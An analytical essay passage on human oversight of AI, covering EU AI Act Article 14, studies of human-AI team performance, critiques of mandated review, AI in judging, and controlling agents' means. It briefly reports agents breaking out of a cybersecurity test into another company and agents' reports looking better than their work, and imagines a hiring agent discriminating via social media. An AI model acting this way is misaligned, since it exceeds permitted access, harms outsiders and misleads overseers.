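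The head of a large laboratory has never been able to read everything her staff do either. She relies on people whose judgement she knows, and who differ enough that one may notice what another overlooks. Sixteen copies of the same model are likely to overlook the same things. Their reports may also look better than the work behind them. According to TechRadar, agents' apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. The researcher could learn something about both problems by reading ten randomly chosen rejected experiments each week. If she would have kept two of them, the agents are choosing her questions more often than she thinks.

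## Human oversight in law and in practice

A researcher at an AI laboratory can decide how much of her agents' work to check, but European law will require that someone be able to check the work of AI in many uses that affect the public. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

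Companies had expected the first of the duties for high-risk systems to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI that is part of a product with its own EU safety rules, such as a medical device.

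### What Article 14 requires

The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the person in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough
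- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

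Suppose the hiring manager oversees a program that ranks 300 applicants. The program's maker can give her a manual, a button that reverses a ranking and a warning about automation bias. These help only if she can tell a bad ranking from a good one. To do that, she needs to know something about the applicants that isn't in the ranking, and she needs time to use it. Article 14 doesn't specify how many rankings she must check. It requires that she be able to stay aware of automation bias, which is easier than overcoming it.

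The stated aim of oversight in Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The case for oversight therefore depends partly on whether it reduces those risks in practice. It won't do much to reduce them if reviewers rarely notice a system's mistakes, or if they replace good decisions with bad ones.

### Whether a reviewer improves the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (0.5 is usually called medium), but they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. On average, an organisation that cared only about the measured result should therefore have used the better one alone.

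When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When people had to create a text, an image or something else, the two together did better, by 0.19. Few experiments tested creative work, so the gain there could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that a person can hand over to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

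An override button provides the same arrangement, and over 95 per cent of the systems in the review worked this way. The combination outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person lowered the AI's performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments shows both effects, using the same design for different tasks.

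| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate at both tasks. It made 27 mistakes in every 100 bird photographs, and people must have corrected at least 17 of them. People working alone did little better than chance on the hotel reviews, and when they worked with the AI they introduced more mistakes than they corrected.

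A little arithmetic shows why review gets harder as machines improve. Suppose a program makes yes-or-no decisions and is right in a share *a* of them. A reviewer overturns a share *c* of its wrong decisions and a share *f* of its right ones. She raises accuracy only if

c × (1 − a) > f × a

If the program is right 73 per cent of the time, she must be at least 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. At 90 per cent she must be more than 9 times as likely, and at 99 per cent more than 99 times. So if the program improves, a reviewer who used to be useful can start to do harm, even if she is as good at reviewing as before.

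The inequality weights all mistakes equally, although some are often worse than others. A reviewer who prevents two wrongful arrests but misses five shoplifters lowers the system's accuracy, yet most people would want to keep her. Experiments that measure only accuracy, speed or quality can't detect this benefit, even though it is close to what Article 14 is for.

The same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), has since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and found nearly the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the comparisons could show the shortfall, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents did nearly all of the review, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. The review included only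 peer-reviewed work, so its findings probably apply more to older models than to those of late 2026.

Results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a tentative finding to investigate further, since those experiments may have differed in other ways too. If further research confirms it, it would support something like Licklider's partnership over having a machine do the whole job and a person check it.

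### Green's case against required review

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 laws, bills, court rulings and guidance documents from around the world. He argues that most of them rely on abilities people don't have, and that this kind of oversight can be worse than none because it makes faulty algorithms look safe.

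Much of his evidence concerns automation bias, which leads people to miss problems the machine doesn't flag and to follow its advice even when they have evidence that it is wrong. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were right three times as often as they really were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explanations of the algorithm's output sometimes lead people to trust wrong recommendations more.

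Overriding the machine often goes badly too. American judges often override the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss trial, mostly to detain people whose scores favored release. In several studies they were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Clinicians who overruled statistical formulas like those Meehl studied also had trouble telling real exceptions from apparent ones.

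Green thinks human overseers fail partly because of the job they are given. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging whether an unexplained prediction is right can be harder than making one.

Green's objection about legitimacy concerns officials who rely on this kind of review anyway. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to use it as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so a score that never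 does is pointless. By relying on the judge's discretion, the court avoided deciding whether the program was good enough to use.

Human review can also shift the blame. When Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false match, the police chief and the companies that made the facial recognition system blamed the officers. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green would require an agency to justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then to win public approval before starting.

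Defenders of required review can reply that people sometimes do it well. Green acknowledges that in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In some experiments, people made better decisions when they had to commit to a provisional answer before seeing the machine's. Defenders could add that careless review should be improved rather than abandoned, as careless restaurant inspections would be, and that without a reviewer the public would face the same faulty algorithm with nobody to stop it.

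Green accepts that just removing the reviewer is no solution, but he says even a perfect reviewer would leave some problems unsolved. If it is wrong for the police to track people's movements by their faces, it is still wrong when a reviewer catches every false match. The defender could fairly answer that this was never the reviewer's job, and that legislators should decide which tools the police may have.

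Green has the stronger case on who should have to supply the evidence. The results of review vary so much that an agency shouldn't assume its own reviewers are effective, and it can test them fairly easily. It could slip 50 cases with known errors into a month's work and count how many the reviewers catch and how many correct decisions they overturn. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it sets no pass mark for such a test.

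### GPT-4o and 31 federal judges

A test with planted errors works only where people agree on what counts as an error. In court, people may agree on what the law says but still disagree about whether a good judge would follow it.

Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) repeated, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges and a group of law students. All of them decided the same simulated appeal in a war crimes case, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) traces to a real case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The case materials came in four versions, which portrayed the defendant as sympathetic or unsympathetic and made the lower court's decision consistent or inconsistent with precedent.

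Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy for the defendant didn't. The students responded similarly, but the federal judges were swayed by sympathy and not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, but none worked.

GPT-4o did better than the judges by the official standard of following the law. Posner and Saran still favour the judges, for two reasons that Norton, a bankruptcy judge, and Rapoport, a law professor, quote in a discussion of the study. One is that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome. The other is that GPT-4o decided like the students, so anyone who thinks professionals are better judges than students must also think they are better judges than GPT-4o.

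The comparison with students is weak. Federal judges may be much better than students at running a trial or assessing a witness and still have a bad habit that students haven't picked up. The experiment tested neither skill. The argument about bad outcomes is more serious, but it depends on sympathy being a good guide to which outcomes are bad. Leniency may be right if a defendant seems sympathetic because he acted under threat, but if it is because his lawyer tells a moving story, an equally guilty man with a duller lawyer will get a worse result.

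Posner later ran a test with a clearer standard, which he described in a lecture in April 2026. The task was to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. It is hard to maintain that people judge better on questions like this one. In the war crimes appeal, the answer depends on how far a judge should bend the law, which a better model wouldn't settle.

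A judge can also follow a rule while trying to change it. Norton, the bankruptcy judge, says that if the law and the evidence compel her to set a bad precedent, she will "hold [her] nose and do it". But she may announce the ruling in court instead of publishing a written opinion, add a footnote saying that she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider. Similarly, a model's strict rulings alone don't show that it can't recognise a bad rule.

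### Judges with an AI assistant

In practice, AI is more likely to assist judges than to replace them. A survey of American federal judges, reported in Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, found that AI is used in their chambers but is not a routine part of most judges' decision-making. A fifth of respondents formally ban their staff from using it.

The largest experiment took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 128,000 Pakistani court opinions and 943 statutes for passages to cite. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, to three groups.

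| What the judges received | Judges | Additional prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and training in how to use it | 1,197 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law | 180 | 25 |
| The general course only | 182 | – |

Districts with more judges in the first group later resolved more cases. In a typical district, where about a fifth of the judges had received both the tool and the training, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent. Appeals per case didn't rise.

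The gain is encouraging for courts with long backlogs, but its size is a little hard to believe. If the trained judges produced all of it, each must have resolved roughly a third more cases, with a tool they consulted about five times a week. The researchers assigned individual judges at random, but court records were available only by district and covered just one year after the training began, so something else about those districts may have contributed.

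The evidence on quality is also preliminary. Judges within the same trial courts heard the appeals, and it will take years to see how often higher courts reverse the decisions. A language model compared opinions that the same judges wrote before and after the trial. It picked the later opinion as better about 59 per cent of the time for trained judges, against 42 per cent for judges without JudgeGPT. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices almost as often as with each other. But the later opinions contained more machine-written text, and language models may rate writing that resembles their own more highly.

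Mehmood and colleagues also had access to the judges' prompts. Nearly 60 per cent asked for information, such as the meaning of a legal concept. In about another fifth, the judge had already decided what she wanted and asked JudgeGPT to draft or edit it. In the remaining fifth, the judge handed over part of the judging, for example by asking what the right decision was or requesting an opinion with little guidance on what to conclude. The training led judges to use JudgeGPT more for summarising and improving text and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers take more work to verify.

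Every judge kept full authority over her cases. Pakistan's Supreme Court had told judges to verify what JudgeGPT produced, but the trial didn't measure whether they did. Before the trial, the average judge decided 115 cases a month and spent about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing, or about 37 minutes per case. A judge with that workload who asks for a complete opinion has a strong reason to accept it after a quick read. Laboratories have similarly found that people can't keep up with reviewing their agents' code.

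### Setting the goal leaves the means open

A judge can read JudgeGPT's answer before she uses it, but an AI agent takes many steps between the instruction and the result and chooses most of them itself.

Suppose the hiring manager tells an agent to find the best person for the customer service job by Friday. The agent can't interview all 300 applicants by then, so it adopts the goal of rejecting 280 of them by Tuesday. It has reason to think that good hires are those who stay, so it searches applicants' social media for signs that they might leave, and marks down a woman who has posted about wanting children. Each step serves the goal the manager set, but the manager never decided that any of them was acceptable, and she would have been appalled by the last one if asked about it.

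She could list forbidden methods, but only the ones she thinks of. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a cybersecurity test had broken into another company, Hugging Face, in July.

The checkers program that Wiener and Samuel argued about also chose its own intermediate aims, but the worst it could do was make a bad move. An agent with access to email and the internet can affect people its user has never heard of. This makes some of the powers in Article 14 less useful. The manager can reverse a ranking before anyone else sees it, but by the time she sees the agent's shortlist, the agent has already emailed rejections to 280 people. The stop button will prevent further emails, but it can't recall the ones already sent.

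Anyone who wants to control an agent has to control some of its means as well as its goal. The manager doesn't need to approve every step, but she could require the agent to ask before doing anything that she can't easily undo or that affects someone outside the company. She could also deny it access to social media. The agent would still make thousands of choices, such as how to weigh a reference against a test score, and she would have to judge those by their results.

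### Better judgement and answerability

Someone may want a person in charge because the person judges better than the machine, which is a comparative claim, or because the person is answerable for the decision, which is one ground for the authority claim. A person is answerable only if those affected can ask her for reasons and challenge her, and if she can suffer consequences for deciding badly.

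It is often unclear which reason a public statement rests on. Panellists at a Harvard Law School event agreed that language models shouldn't make the final decision in a legal dispute, but the school's account of their views is that such products aren't ready to replace judges "at least not yet", which sounds like a claim about today's products. In February 2026, a US appeals court commented on a district judge who had told a newspaper about using AI in a case. The opinion, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), quotes a senator's remark that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". It adds that the public mustn't perceive judges as outsourcing that judgment, a concern that a more accurate model wouldn't address.

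Posner gave the clearest example of answerability in his lecture. When a case is so close that it could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". Humans flip coins no better than machines do, so his reason can't be that humans have better judgement. He also doubted that the reasons an AI gives are the real causes of its decisions, though he said something similar about human judges, whose published reasons often differ from their real ones. But because a judge signs her decision, the losing side can hold her to her stated reasons on appeal, and her reputation suffers if they are bad.

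A company can be answerable too. If one of its lifts falls, we hold it responsible without asking for a human operator in every lift. Answerability therefore requires someone with real control over the system to explain it and put it right, but it doesn't always require a person to make each decision. In Detroit, the department instead punished the officers, whose mistakes were real, for the failings of a system they hadn't chosen and couldn't fix.

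Putting a manager's name on each decision is not enough either. If she signs a ranking without reading it, she can only repeat the program's reasons to a rejected applicant, so automation bias also weakens the argument for human oversight that rests on answerability. She doesn't have to judge better than the program, but she has to understand its decision well enough to defend it and have the time and authority to refuse it.

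The two reasons support different arrangements.

| Arrangement | If people should decide because they judge better | If people should decide because they are answerable |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every case | Makes sense where people are more accurate than the machine and have time | Makes sense where each person affected is owed a human decision |
| A person reviews selected cases | Makes sense where people are better at a recognisable minority of cases | Makes sense if anyone affected can easily get a review |
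| People control the goals and can shut the system down | Makes sense where people can't improve single decisions but can judge the overall results | Makes sense where it is enough that an institution answers for the system |

Reviewing every case is the most expensive form of oversight, and the experiments give little evidence that it improves decisions once the machine is clearly better than people at making them. A stronger reason for it is that it makes a person answerable for each decision, but this justifies the cost only when the decision is grave. Weizenbaum would have insisted on such review in child custody cases, for example, though few people would want it for parking fines.

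Having people review only selected cases can improve results even if they are less accurate than the machine overall. In an invented example, a benefits office has 900 routine claims and 100 unusual ones, such as a claim from a man who lives on a boat. The program decides 95 per cent of the routine claims and 50 per cent of the unusual ones correctly. A clerk decides 85 per cent of the routine claims and 80 per cent of the unusual ones correctly.

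| Who decides | Routine claims right | Unusual claims right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program decides everything | 855 | 50 | 905 |
| The clerk decides everything | 765 | 80 | 845 |
| The program decides routine claims, the clerk unusual ones | 855 | 80 | **935** |

The gain depends on the program identifying which claims are unusual. If it passes on only half of them, the total falls to 920, and the ones it keeps are likely to be those it is wrongly confident about. The office could reduce this risk by also sending the clerk a random sample. Chang's proposal to pass hard choices to people is also a form of selective review, although she wants people involved so that they can commit to an option, not because they are more likely to find the right one.

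If the aim is answerability, claimants should be able to choose which cases are reviewed. Green objects that a right to request a review puts the burden on people the system has already harmed, many of whom won't know they can ask. An office could partly answer this objection by having a person review every refusal, whether or not the claimant asks, and leaving approvals to the program.

Control over goals and shutdown requires the least of any single reviewer, and it may be the only practical form of oversight for systems that make thousands of decisions an hour. Someone still has to collect the evidence that would justify changing the goals or shutting the system down, such as how often appeals succeed or whether one group of claimants does much worse than another. The office also needs staff who can assess claims without the program, because automation can erode the skills of the people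 it assists. If nobody there can do so, claimants won't get paid when the program is switched off.
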